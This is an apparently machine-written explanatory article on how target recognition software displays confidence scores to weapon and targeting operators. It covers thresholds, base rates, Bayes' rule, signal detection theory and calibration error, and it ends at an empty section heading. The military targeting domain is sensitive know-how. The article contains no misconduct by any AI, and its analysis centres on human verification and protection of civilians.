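# Displaying machine confidence and uncertainty to weapon and targeting operators

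## What target recognition systems tell their operators

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds possible targets in data from sensors such as thermal cameras, radar, sonar or plain video, and sorts them into classes such as tank, truck or patrol boat. When the software only advises a person who makes the decision, engineers call it aided target recognition (AiTR), and most existing systems are of this kind. In the engineering textbook *Automatic target recognition*, Schachter (2020) writes that these systems give statistical output to a person who is short of time, and that presenting it in an easily understood form is a hard interface problem.

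*Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) counted more than 75 versions of target recognition software that the U.S. Army had evaluated since the early 1980s. The early versions found at most 70% of the targets, even in scenes with little clutter, and recognised vehicle types hardly better than chance. Neural networks have since replaced those methods, and the Army is now testing the software on fighting vehicles, small drones and command systems.

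Along with a label, target recognition software can output a number indicating how well the data fit that label. Whether seeing the number helps operators make better decisions depends partly on what it represents and how much of that information the display shows.

### From sensor image to yes-or-no box

When a helicopter's thermal camera views a T-72 tank at the edge of a wood, it turns heat into a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value. The operator and the software may get different versions of this image. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an earlier edition of Schachter's textbook, gives the example of software that works on 14-bit images (about 16,000 shades) at 120 frames per second while the person watches 8-bit video (256 shades) at 30. An operator who sees nothing inside a box drawn by the software may therefore be looking at different evidence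 from what the software used.

A prescreener scans the image for anything that stands out from its surroundings. It picks up a tank, and probably also a hot patch of ground and a gap between two trees. A classifier then examines a small cut-out around each detection, rejects what looks like clutter and assigns the rest to categories in a fixed hierarchy that narrows from vehicle to tank to T-72. It computes a number for every category, for example 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for armoured personnel carrier. These sum to one because the classifier divides a fixed total among the classes on its list. Some systems pass on only the highest value and its label, so the operator reads "tank, 0.80" without learning whether the second-highest value was for another armoured vehicle or a truck.

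A target recognition system might label an object a tank and give it a confidence score of 0.80. That score is a probability only under certain conditions, one of which is that the training images resemble the current scene. Testers have to check the score's calibration, meaning whether 80% of the objects that score 0.80 really are tanks.

The system then applies a threshold. If the designers set it at 0.75, the tank gets a box. A second tank, half hidden by branches, scores 0.74 and gets no box, while a third scores 0.99 and gets a box identical to the first one's. The threshold reduces a continuous score to a yes or no, and the operator cannot recover the score unless the display also shows it.

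Lowering the threshold detects more tanks but also marks more rocks as targets. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of targets detected against the share of non-targets wrongly reported at every possible threshold. An Army notice about finding explosive hazards asked industry for automatic target recognition that holds or raises the probability of detection while holding or lowering the false alarm rate (DefenseScoop, 2026). Improving both at once requires software or sensors that better separate targets from clutter, because changing the threshold improves one only by worsening the other.

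There is also no natural confidence threshold for accepting a detection. *SAFARI* (2026) describes an autonomous system for inspecting hazardous sites, built on an object detector whose scores stayed below 0.6 even for clear, well-lit objects. Its designers therefore set the threshold at 0.12. The system still correctly identified 14 of the 17 objects placed in its baseline missions, partly because it adds up repeated weak detections of the same object. A score of 0.5 is high for that detector, but someone new to the display would read it as a 50% chance of being correct.

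A hard cutoff also causes problems when scores change, as they do whenever a target turns, hides or comes closer. Larkin, Geuss and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory warned in the DSIAC Journal (2020) that highlights would then jump between categories, from red to green or on to off, and that the flicker would draw the soldier's attention away from everything else. They recommended "soft" highlighting, which grows more opaque as certainty rises, so that doubtful objects stay faintly visible instead of disappearing.

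Other designs show the operator a numerical confidence score. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, describes a submarine periscope display that draws a box around each vessel and lists its distance, class and confidence score beside it. In the paper's example, the classifier gives one boat 28% for "training ship" and 20% for "patrol boat". Because one label is broadly civilian and the other military, the display shows a warning that prompts the officer to look. The boat turns out to be a whaler, whose harpoon had raised the military score. The design has not been trialled, but it shows how keeping the second-ranked label could let a system warn operators when it cannot clearly separate a civilian vessel from a military one.

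### Who reads the display, and for what

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person or object is friendly, hostile or neutral, so recognising a tank is only part of it. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) set out a four-stage model in which the operator detects something, classifies it as a kind of object, identifies its allegiance, and acts according to the rules of engagement.

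Newcomers can easily misread the word "identify". In the engineering usage that Ratches and colleagues record, it means naming a target's exact type, as in telling a Ford from a Chevrolet, and does not include determining its allegiance. A display could therefore report a T-72 as "identified" at 0.95 in a war where both sides drive T-72s. The score would apply only to the type, not to whether the tank is friend or foe.

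The same paper repeats an old rule of thumb from the engineer John Johnson that a person needs one pair of light and dark lines across an object to detect it, four to recognise it and eight to identify it. When software draws a box around a distant object, the operator may have to wait until it is closer to check the label by eye, and until then may have little besides the confidence score to judge by.

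How much an operator can do with a score depends on the job. A rifleman goes through all four stages alone, in seconds. *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon* (Tweedell, 2022) describes ways to keep a box locked to a target's last known position for such a user. In the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, researchers want small drones to send detections to the infantry squad as well. A vehicle gunner has better optics but may get only a yes-or-no answer. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, an Army official explains that the algorithm of ATLAS, a gunner's aid, determines whether something is a target and then swings the weapon towards it. BAE Systems has also prepared target recognition for the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut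 AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025).

An uncertain score is most useful to an operator who has time to act on the uncertainty. Image analysts, who work mostly on detection and classification, can often ask for another look. In a second scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an officer guarding a camp sees a group of moving people in an aerial image. The software gives a high score to "people", similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a slightly lower score to "digging". The officer points a camera at the group and sees children playing.

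Air defence and naval operators mostly watch tracks, the moving symbols that stand for aircraft or ships, and seldom see a picture of the target. Evidence about a track's identity arrives late and in pieces. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, points out that the rules of engagement determine how confident operators must be before they engage. Farrell gives the example of a hostile track and a civilian track that cross. Once they separate, nobody can tell which is which, yet each symbol may still show the identity it had before.

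A commander further back sees a map that other people and programs have already filled in. The head of the Army's 4th Infantry Division, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, summed up one such system's output as "That's a tank." *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* instead adds uncertainty about machine-recognised identities to the map, as labels or as dots that open when the cursor passes over them.

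### Four things called confidence

All these people use the word "confidence", and they mean at least four things by it.

A confidence score applies to a single case, such as 0.80 for an object labeled a tank. System reliability is the share of all its judgments that a system gets right under stated conditions. A system that is right 90% of the time can still give a particular object a score of 0.55. Researchers also confuse the two. In the experiments in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants in the "high-confidence" condition were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. They saw no score for the aircraft they were judging, so the results provide evidence about trust in a system's record but little about scores for individual cases.

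Reliability figures are less certain than they look, because they come from tests and apply on the battlefield only as far as conditions there resemble the test. Rare errors are also hard to measure. Testers would have to establish what is on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*.

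Confidence can also refer to position. Every reported location has some target location error, which is independent of the class score. The software may label an object "tank" with a score of 0.95 and still place it fifty metres from its true position. This error hardly matters to a gunner who has the target in the sight, but it can determine who is hit when artillery fires at map coordinates.

The last meaning is the operator's own confidence. In one model that Bryant and Smith describe, soldiers combine what they see with what they know, classify the object, judge how confident they are in that classification and then choose what to do. The machine's score is at most one input. A soldier who has just watched friendly troops climb out of a vehicle can rightly feel certain about it even if its score is 0.5.

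A low score for a single case does not show why it is low. The data may be noisy because of dust or distance, or because the target is only six pixels wide, and more frames or a closer look will often fix that. Another possible cause is that the training data contained nothing like the object. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. More frames of a whaler would not help a classifier that has no class for whalers.

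Lack of knowledge can even produce a high score. In Farrell's example, one doctor puts a patient's headaches at 99% migraine and 1% stroke, and another puts them at 99% allergies and 1% stroke. The standard rules for combining evidence multiply the two opinions. Migraine and allergies drop out because each got zero from one of the doctors, which leaves only stroke, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rules then rescale the remaining total to one, so stroke becomes 100% certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Farrell's preferred method skips the rescaling and assigns the other 0.9999 to "something that is not on the list". A targeting display whose software always rescales cannot show that answer.

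### Hits, false alarms and the two ways to change them

To find out whether a display helps, researchers need to score the person as well as the machine. Each decision by a soldier who must shoot enemies and spare friends has one of four outcomes. Shooting an enemy is a hit, and failing to shoot one is a miss. Shooting a friend is a false alarm, and holding fire on a friend is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of enemies shot, and the false alarm rate F is the share of friends shot.

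Neither rate means much alone, since a soldier who fires at everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory therefore combines them into two measures. Sensitivity, how well a person tells targets from non-targets, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias, how readily the person calls something a target, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that the impressions made by friends and by enemies follow bell curves of the same width.

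Suppose 100 enemies and 100 friends appear. One soldier shoots 84 of the enemies and 16 of the friends, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0, which means no bias toward shooting or holding fire. Another shoots 93 enemies and 31 friends. For this soldier, z(H) is about 1.5 and z(F) about −0.5, so d′ is again 2, but c is −0.5. The second soldier tells enemies from friends no better than the first but fires more readily, and so shoots nine more enemies and fifteen more friends. Moving the threshold in recognition software makes the same kind of trade between enemies correctly identified and friends mistaken for enemies.

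Bryant and Smith had thirty volunteers play a dismounted soldier in a modified video game, in ten blocks of ten friends and ten enemies. The sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and pausing, but in eight of the blocks two figures on one side had a single feature of the other. This did not change the volunteers' sensitivity, meaning how well they told friend from enemy, but it did change their bias, meaning how ready they were to shoot. They became slightly readier when some enemies had a friend's feature, and much more reluctant when some friends had an enemy's. All the volunteers played the blocks in the same order, which is a weakness, though hit rates in the identical first and last blocks did not differ significantly. A confidence display could likewise make soldiers more cautious without making them any better at telling friend from enemy. That would look like a success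 in an experiment that counted only friendly-fire errors.

Compliance means acting on an aid's alert, and reliance, in the narrow sense, means taking no action when there is no alert. The broader term "appropriate reliance" covers both, and means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, at a rate that depends partly on how rare real targets are. Misses make reliance dangerous. A score printed on a box can inform only compliance, because a target without a box, such as the half-hidden tank at 0.74, has no score displayed.

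### What designers hope for, and what they fear

The argument for showing confidence is that it lets operators judge each alert separately. An operator who knows only a system's average record has to trust all its alerts equally, but a score for each one could let the operator accept the strong detections and study the weak ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) states the same hope for medicine, that scores help users determine when to trust or distrust the output. In the DSIAC Journal, Larkin and colleagues also expected soldiers to make better decisions if the uncertainty is "properly displayed".

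Operators may ignore a confidence score shown as a percentage beside the box around an object. They have to look for the number separately and remember which object it belongs to, and a soldier under fire has little attention or memory to spare.

Operators may also misread displayed uncertainty. Weather maps draw a hurricane's possible path as a cone that widens with time, and many viewers think the widening means the storm will grow. Gardony and colleagues note that error bars frequently mislead even experts. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) sensibly tells designers of ordinary apps to learn what their confidence values mean before showing them, and to prefer familiar concepts to bare numbers. But it also advises hiding results when confidence is low, which in a weapon sight would bring back the problem of the hidden tank.

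A score displayed as 0.83 can seem more precise than it is. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that engineers use "confidence" loosely for such scores, and gives the example of a tank whose reported score is 0.8 while the actual score has an 80% chance of lying between 0.7 and 0.9. Developers sometimes put similar bounds around a system's overall test results, but generally without the rigorous statistical model needed to justify them. An operator who engages the vehicle marked 0.83 before the one marked 0.80 may be acting on a difference that isn't real.

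## Base rates and what an alert is worth

Suppose target recognition software examines 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front line. It draws a box around 95% of the targets and, by mistake, around 5% of the other vehicles. How often a box is right also depends on the base rate, the share of targets among all the vehicles examined, which is determined by the traffic rather than the software. An operator who overlooks the base rate might expect a box to be right about 95% of the time.

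If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, the software boxes 19 of them. It also boxes 5% of the other 980, or 49 vehicles. The operator sees 68 boxes, and 19 of them, or 28%, are correct. On roads where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, the same software produces 475 correct boxes and 25 false ones, so 95% of its boxes are correct.

### From hit rate to predictive value

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV). To get a general formula, write H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. A fraction b of all vehicles are targets and a fraction H of those get a box, so correct alerts make up H × b of everything examined. False alerts make up F × (1 − b). Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives

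PPV = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)].

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alert is right = b/(1 − b) × H/F.

The odds before any alert (the prior odds) are b/(1 − b), here 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is H/F, here 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a target is 19 times as likely as a non-target to set off an alert. Multiplying the two gives the odds after an alert, 19 to 49, which is a probability of about 28%. Engineers can measure the likelihood ratio on a test range, but not the prior odds, because those change with the place and the week.

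The absence of a box is much better evidence that a vehicle is not a target than a box is that it is one. Of the 932 vehicles without a box, 931 are not targets, a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for managers of U.S. defence programmes, describes hit and false alarm rates as the developer's view of a system and predictive values as the operator's. In its example, a cargo scanner alarms on 90 of 100 threats and on 500 of 10,000 harmless items. The developer sees 90% detection and 5% false alarms, while the operator sees 590 alarms, of which 15% are real. Cazares recommends testing with equal numbers of threats and harmless items, which is cheap, and then calculating the predictive values for the base rate that records or intelligence suggest for the real mission.

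She also shows how to improve a system with a poor predictive value. The 590 suspect items go to a more complex and expensive scanner, which alarms on 88 of the 90 threats and 20 of the 500 harmless items. Of the final alarms, 81% are real, and the two scanners together still catch 88 of the original 100 threats. Much of the improvement comes from the first scanner raising the base rate for the second from 1% to 15%. An operator who examines each box before acting serves as the second scanner. How much that examination adds depends on whether the person and the software make different mistakes. A hot rock that the software classifies as a tank may also look like a tank to somebody viewing the same thermal image.

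All this assumes a countable set of objects. When software scans open ground for buried bombs, nobody can say how many non-bombs a kilometre of road contains. Cazares therefore recommends counting false alarms per kilometre or per hour. The predictive value can still be calculated if someone can estimate the density of real targets. With one false alarm every 10 kilometres, one bomb every 100 kilometres and 90% detection, a convoy driving 100 kilometres would get an average of ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

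### Why a score of 90% can mean 16%

The calibration of a confidence score also depends on the base rate, even though the score describes an individual object. Suppose testers check a system on equal numbers of targets and non-targets and find that 90% of the objects scoring 0.90 are targets. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so a score of 0.90 has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9. On the roads where 2% of vehicles are targets, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, so a vehicle scoring 0.90 there has a 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%, chance of being a target.

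Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier in this example. Tanks and trucks look exactly as they did in testing, and only the mix has changed. (When their appearance changes as well, scores can fail in ways that this correction does not repair.)

The distortion is worst at the top of the scale. A displayed score of 0.99 corresponds to a 67% chance that an object on those roads is a target. A 90% chance requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 441, which corresponds to a displayed score of 0.998. A screen that rounds to whole percentages would therefore show "99%" when the real chance is 67% and "100%" when it is 90%.

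Programmers can build the correction into the software if someone supplies the base rate, but that rate is hard to choose. Targets might make up 2% of all vehicles in a district, 10% of those on one road, and 40% of those on that road in the hour after a report of an armoured column. Each figure gives a different corrected score, and no rule settles which group a vehicle belongs to. The same evidence is also counted twice if the software already uses the report of the column and an operator who has read it becomes more confident for that reason. Operators can avoid this only if the display states which base rate the score assumes.

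### How sure an operator has to be

Even a correct probability does not settle what to do. Decision theory provides a threshold. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, C(false alarm) the cost of acting against a non-target, and C(miss) the cost of leaving a real target alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and holding back has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

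p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. Acting on a box that is right 28% of the time makes sense if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

Whether an alert is worth acting on depends heavily on the action. An alert that has a 28% chance of being right, or even 5%, can justify turning a camera towards a truck, because checking a harmless one takes only a few seconds. It does not justify firing at the truck. A low predictive value therefore does not by itself make a system bad. In an experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that a system producing four false alarms for every miss improved both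 accuracy and performance on a second task, and they concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms. The danger is that an operator may treat a box on the display as a reason to shoot when the designer set the alert threshold only for looking.

The formula omits several things that matter when an error can kill someone. It requires the harm from both errors to be measured in the same unit, so somebody has to decide how many dead civilians equal one missed rocket launcher. It doesn't account for who is harmed, though a soldier's own unit suffers most from a miss, while strangers suffer from a false alarm. It counts no harm from correct decisions, although hitting a real target can also kill people nearby. It also allows only two choices, but an operator can often wait for a better view. Waiting is worth more when one error is irreversible and the other may not be,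 since a launcher that escapes may reappear tomorrow.

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions favour civilian status in cases of doubt. The United States has not ratified that treaty. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the 2015 US Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The manual's objection was that a presumption could reward defenders who fail to keep fighters apart from civilians. The 2023 revision reversed this position and, in the text that the Lieber Institute quotes, says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

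Weighing only the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms can conflict with that presumption. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the formula favors firing at people who each have an 11% chance of being fighters, although about nine in ten of those shot would be protected. An 11% chance hardly seems enough to "indicate" a military objective, but the manual gives no percentage that would be. When the Department of Defense announced the revision, it stressed both the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets and the freedom to act quickly on a good-faith assessment. Voss (2023) argues in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* that the changes create confusion about how to carry them out.

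Base rates make the legal question even harder. Suppose 95% of the adults in an abandoned town are fighters. A person there who has done nothing visible has a 95% chance of being a fighter before any sensor has examined them. Under Bayes' rule, this 95% is equivalent to one based on sensor evidence. Whether it counts as information about *this* person is a legal and moral question. A single corrected score would hide that question, because the operator could not tell how much of the number came from the image and how much from the town's base rate.

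### Whether people use the numbers

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested which figures about a detector's performance help people most. Sixty university students steered a simulated drone swarm while searching the drones' photographs for a person. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. One group learned the detector's system reliability, another its positive and negative predictive values, and another its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of threat-free cases in which it stayed silent). All three groups used both a weaker and a stronger detector.

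The same 50 cases produced very different figures for the weaker detector. Its system reliability was 74%. It was right 54% of the time when it gave an alert and 92% of the time when it stayed silent. Its hit rate was 87% and its correct-rejection rate was 69%.

Knowing the predictive values had a large effect on what people did when the detector was silent. With the weaker detector, people who knew those values neither checked nor reported anything in 84% of the silences, compared with 47% for people who knew the system reliability and 38% for people who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. This left the people with predictive values more time for steering. Across both detectors, people with hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks.

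But the type of information did not significantly affect how often people accepted an alert without checking it, how accurately they detected threats or how much they trusted the detector. With the weaker detector, accuracy was between 84% and 86% in every group. The numbers helped people divide their attention but did not help them tell true alerts from false ones, since a predictive value is the same for every alert.

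Du and colleagues regard leaving 92% of silences unchecked as close to ideal, because 92% of the silences were correct. That standard is doubtful. A person who cannot tell which 8% of the silences hide a threat has the same reason to check each one, so checking is worthwhile either for all of them or for none, and checking a random 8% has no special benefit. Every group in the experiment also saw figures, so the results cannot show how much better any of the figures is than showing none.

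The experiment's main lesson for specifications is that hit rates, which manufacturers usually have, are hard for people to use because they must be combined with the base rate. People may not know the base rate, and nobody told the participants in this experiment that it was 30%. They may know it and disregard it, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Or they may mistake the chance of an alert given a threat for the chance of a threat given an alert. With a hit rate of 87%, someone making that last mistake would think an alert had an 87% chance of being correct, when the true figure is 54% at a base rate of 30% and 5% at a base rate of 2%. Counts such as "19 of 68 alerts" may help, because people in earlier research cited by Du and colleagues reasoned more accurately from whole numbers of cases than from probabilities.

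People who have experienced a system's alerts adjust to how often they are real without calculating it. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people did a tracking task and responded to occasional warnings, with bonuses and penalties for both. When most warnings were real, people responded quickly. When the share of real warnings was middling to low, responses split into a fast cluster and a slow one, and when it was low, most were slow. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that fast responses predominated in that experiment when at least 39% of warnings were real, and slow ones when 25% were. The 28% in the vehicle example is just above the level at which slow responses predominated.

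Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies, including the slow responses, were close to optimal for the rewards on offer. Someone who is slow to leave useful work for a warning that is usually false may be behaving sensibly. In the laboratory, though, the researchers set the penalty for a late response, and the participants knew what it was. An operator watching a dull screen is bothered by false alarms every few minutes and may never see the consequences of the one late response that matters.

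Manzey and colleagues isolated the effect of the base rate by changing only how often real faults occurred in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, but 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its alarms were correct, depending on the base rate. In an experiment with 56 students who could not check the alarms, people in the 10% condition eventually responded to about 16% of alarms, while people in the 70% and 90% conditions responded to nearly all.

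Those averages combine quite different strategies. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, three responded to nearly every alarm, and the other 16 responded to only some. Responding to a share of alarms that roughly equals their predictive value is called probability matching, and it wastes information. If 70% of alarms are real, following all of them gives the right answer 70% of the time, while following a random 70% of them gives the right answer only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

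When another 80 students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds, they almost stopped ignoring alarms. Those whose alarms were right 10% of the time checked nearly everything and made the correct decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for those whose alarms were right 90% of the time, who accepted most of them unchecked. Checking took time from their other task, ordering chemicals. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less placed about 61 correct orders on average, against about 75 in the experiment without checks. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds changed little, although adding another task did affect how people responded. For targeting, this suggests that a low predictive value does the most harm where the operator is busy or has no independent way to check an alarm.

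People also do not fully ignore worthless alerts. In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants adjusted only partly to how good the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless ones to the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. A box drawn on the image of a vehicle combines the two in the same way.

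### When targets, or friends, are rare

Low base rates also make people miss a larger share of targets when they search for themselves, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, cutting its frequency from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%. An operator watching for the one vehicle in fifty that the software might have left unboxed is in the same position as those searchers.

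*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, while their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, but its direction is hardly in doubt. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare threatening objects as they did other rare ones, so being dangerous does not seem to make a target less likely to be overlooked.

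Part of this reluctance follows from Bayes' rule. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the base rate is 2%, an observer should report a target only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely with a target present as with none. The reluctance does harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which Bayes' rule does not justify. Of seven remedies tested in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

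When almost everyone is an enemy, people tend to make the opposite error and shoot friends. In *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) had students clear the rooms of a building with infrared guns, shooting at people with hats and sparing people without. The students shot more friends when 89% of the people were foes than when 50% or 11% were, with little difference between the two lower proportions, though only seven students provided usable results. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (2016) found the same pattern in a computer version with 30 participants. Wrongful responses rose at an increasing rate as the share of "shoot" images went from 50% to 95%, even though the researchers announced the share before each round. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision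 Performance*, soldiers wrongly fired in about 40% of the cases that called for holding fire, in a task where most cases called for shooting.

### Whether experience can replace the arithmetic

Operators arguably do not need predictive values on a screen, because there is good evidence that people adjust readily to the alerts they meet. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could estimate their alarm's hits and errors quite accurately after 100 practice decisions with a buzzer for every mistake. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people accept more alerts unchecked as the positive predictive value rises. In his own experiments, people used feedback after each decision to adjust separately to alerts and to silences. Telling them the likelihoods in advance made the adjustment only slightly faster.

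Those participants learned the correct answer within seconds of every decision, and the base rate stayed fixed for the whole block. Such conditions are rare in war. An operator who lets a boxed vehicle drive on may never find out what it was, and one who watches a strike from several kilometres away may not be able to tell from the wreck. Misses are even harder to learn from because the software doesn't box them. In the example with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, the software leaves one target unboxed, along with 931 vehicles that aren't targets.

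Operators also gain experience slowly when targets are rare. If someone established the truth about all 68 boxes, the operator's best estimate of the predictive value would be 28%, but with so few cases the plausible range would be about 17% to 39%. By the time enough alerts have accumulated to narrow that range, the front may have moved and the base rate may have changed.

Long experience of false alarms can correctly teach a crew that most alarms mean little, but that lesson can be dangerous when a real attack comes. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a U.S. warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. According to the press report that Cazares cites, someone had switched off the audible alarm on the ship's radar warning system because its frequent beeps were a nuisance, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.

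Caruso and colleagues found that even accurate feedback enlarged the low-prevalence effect when it followed every decision, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe how, in simple sorting tasks without feedback, people start calling doubtful items targets when real targets become rare. An analyst who sorts vehicles for weeks without learning the outcomes might do the same, though experiments with more realistic searches have mostly found that people without feedback lose their reluctance to report rare targets without becoming too ready to report them.

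Feedback is probably good enough in a few military jobs. A team that digs up every spot its bomb detector marks learns within the hour whether each alert was right, whatever the team decided beforehand. An image analyst who can keep a camera on a vehicle until its crew climbs out gets nearly as good feedback. Neither learns much about what the software failed to mark. Gunners, air defence crews and anyone directing fire beyond their own sight have to get most of their practice in simulators, where the instructor sets the base rate. If half the vehicles in the training scenes are targets, a crew will correctly learn that a box is right 95% of the time in those scenes, and will then expect the same accuracy on a road where it is right 28% of the time.

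## Whether the machine's scores deserve belief

Correcting a score for the base rate makes sense only if the score matched the outcomes in testing. Engineers can check that without operators by running the software on images whose contents they know.

### Where the number comes from

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces a raw number, called a logit, for every class on its list. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores between zero and one:

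score for class c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_c is the logit for class c and the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 4.00 for tank, 2.33 for truck and 1.23 for armoured personnel carrier give the scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in the earlier T-72 example. Any three logits, even those for a picture of a cow, would give scores that obey the basic rules of probability, without any guarantee of calibration. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle gave scores that were too close to zero and one.

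Training tends to push scores up. The network learns by reducing a penalty, −log(score of the correct class), which keeps shrinking even after the network labels every training image correctly. Doubling the three logits above keeps "tank" as the highest-scoring class but raises its score from 0.80 to 0.96 and cuts the penalty from 0.22 to 0.04. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes the common overconfidence of neural networks to this kind of overfitting.

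### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. Suppose they have 200 detections:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
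| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the line mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average score_b|,

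where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. Here the ECE is 0.11. That understates the problem for an operator who acts only on the highest scores, which average 94% in a bin where 78% of detections are correct.

A low ECE does not make scores useful. Software that gave all 200 detections a score of 0.65, the overall share correct, would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone tell correct detections from wrong ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which every answer scores 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. The equivalent in targeting would be a classifier whose only errors were labelling bridge-laying vehicles as tanks.

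ECE also depends on what testers count as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied a detector of people in infrared drone images, where a person typically fills less than 0.1% of the picture. Testers usually accept a box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall, a box two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically reaches only 30% and counts as wrong, although an operator would see it sitting on the person. A training method that used this rule was meant to improve calibration, but it slightly raised the calibration error, from 0.069 to 0.076, in the images where people stood out least.

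### Repairs and what they guarantee

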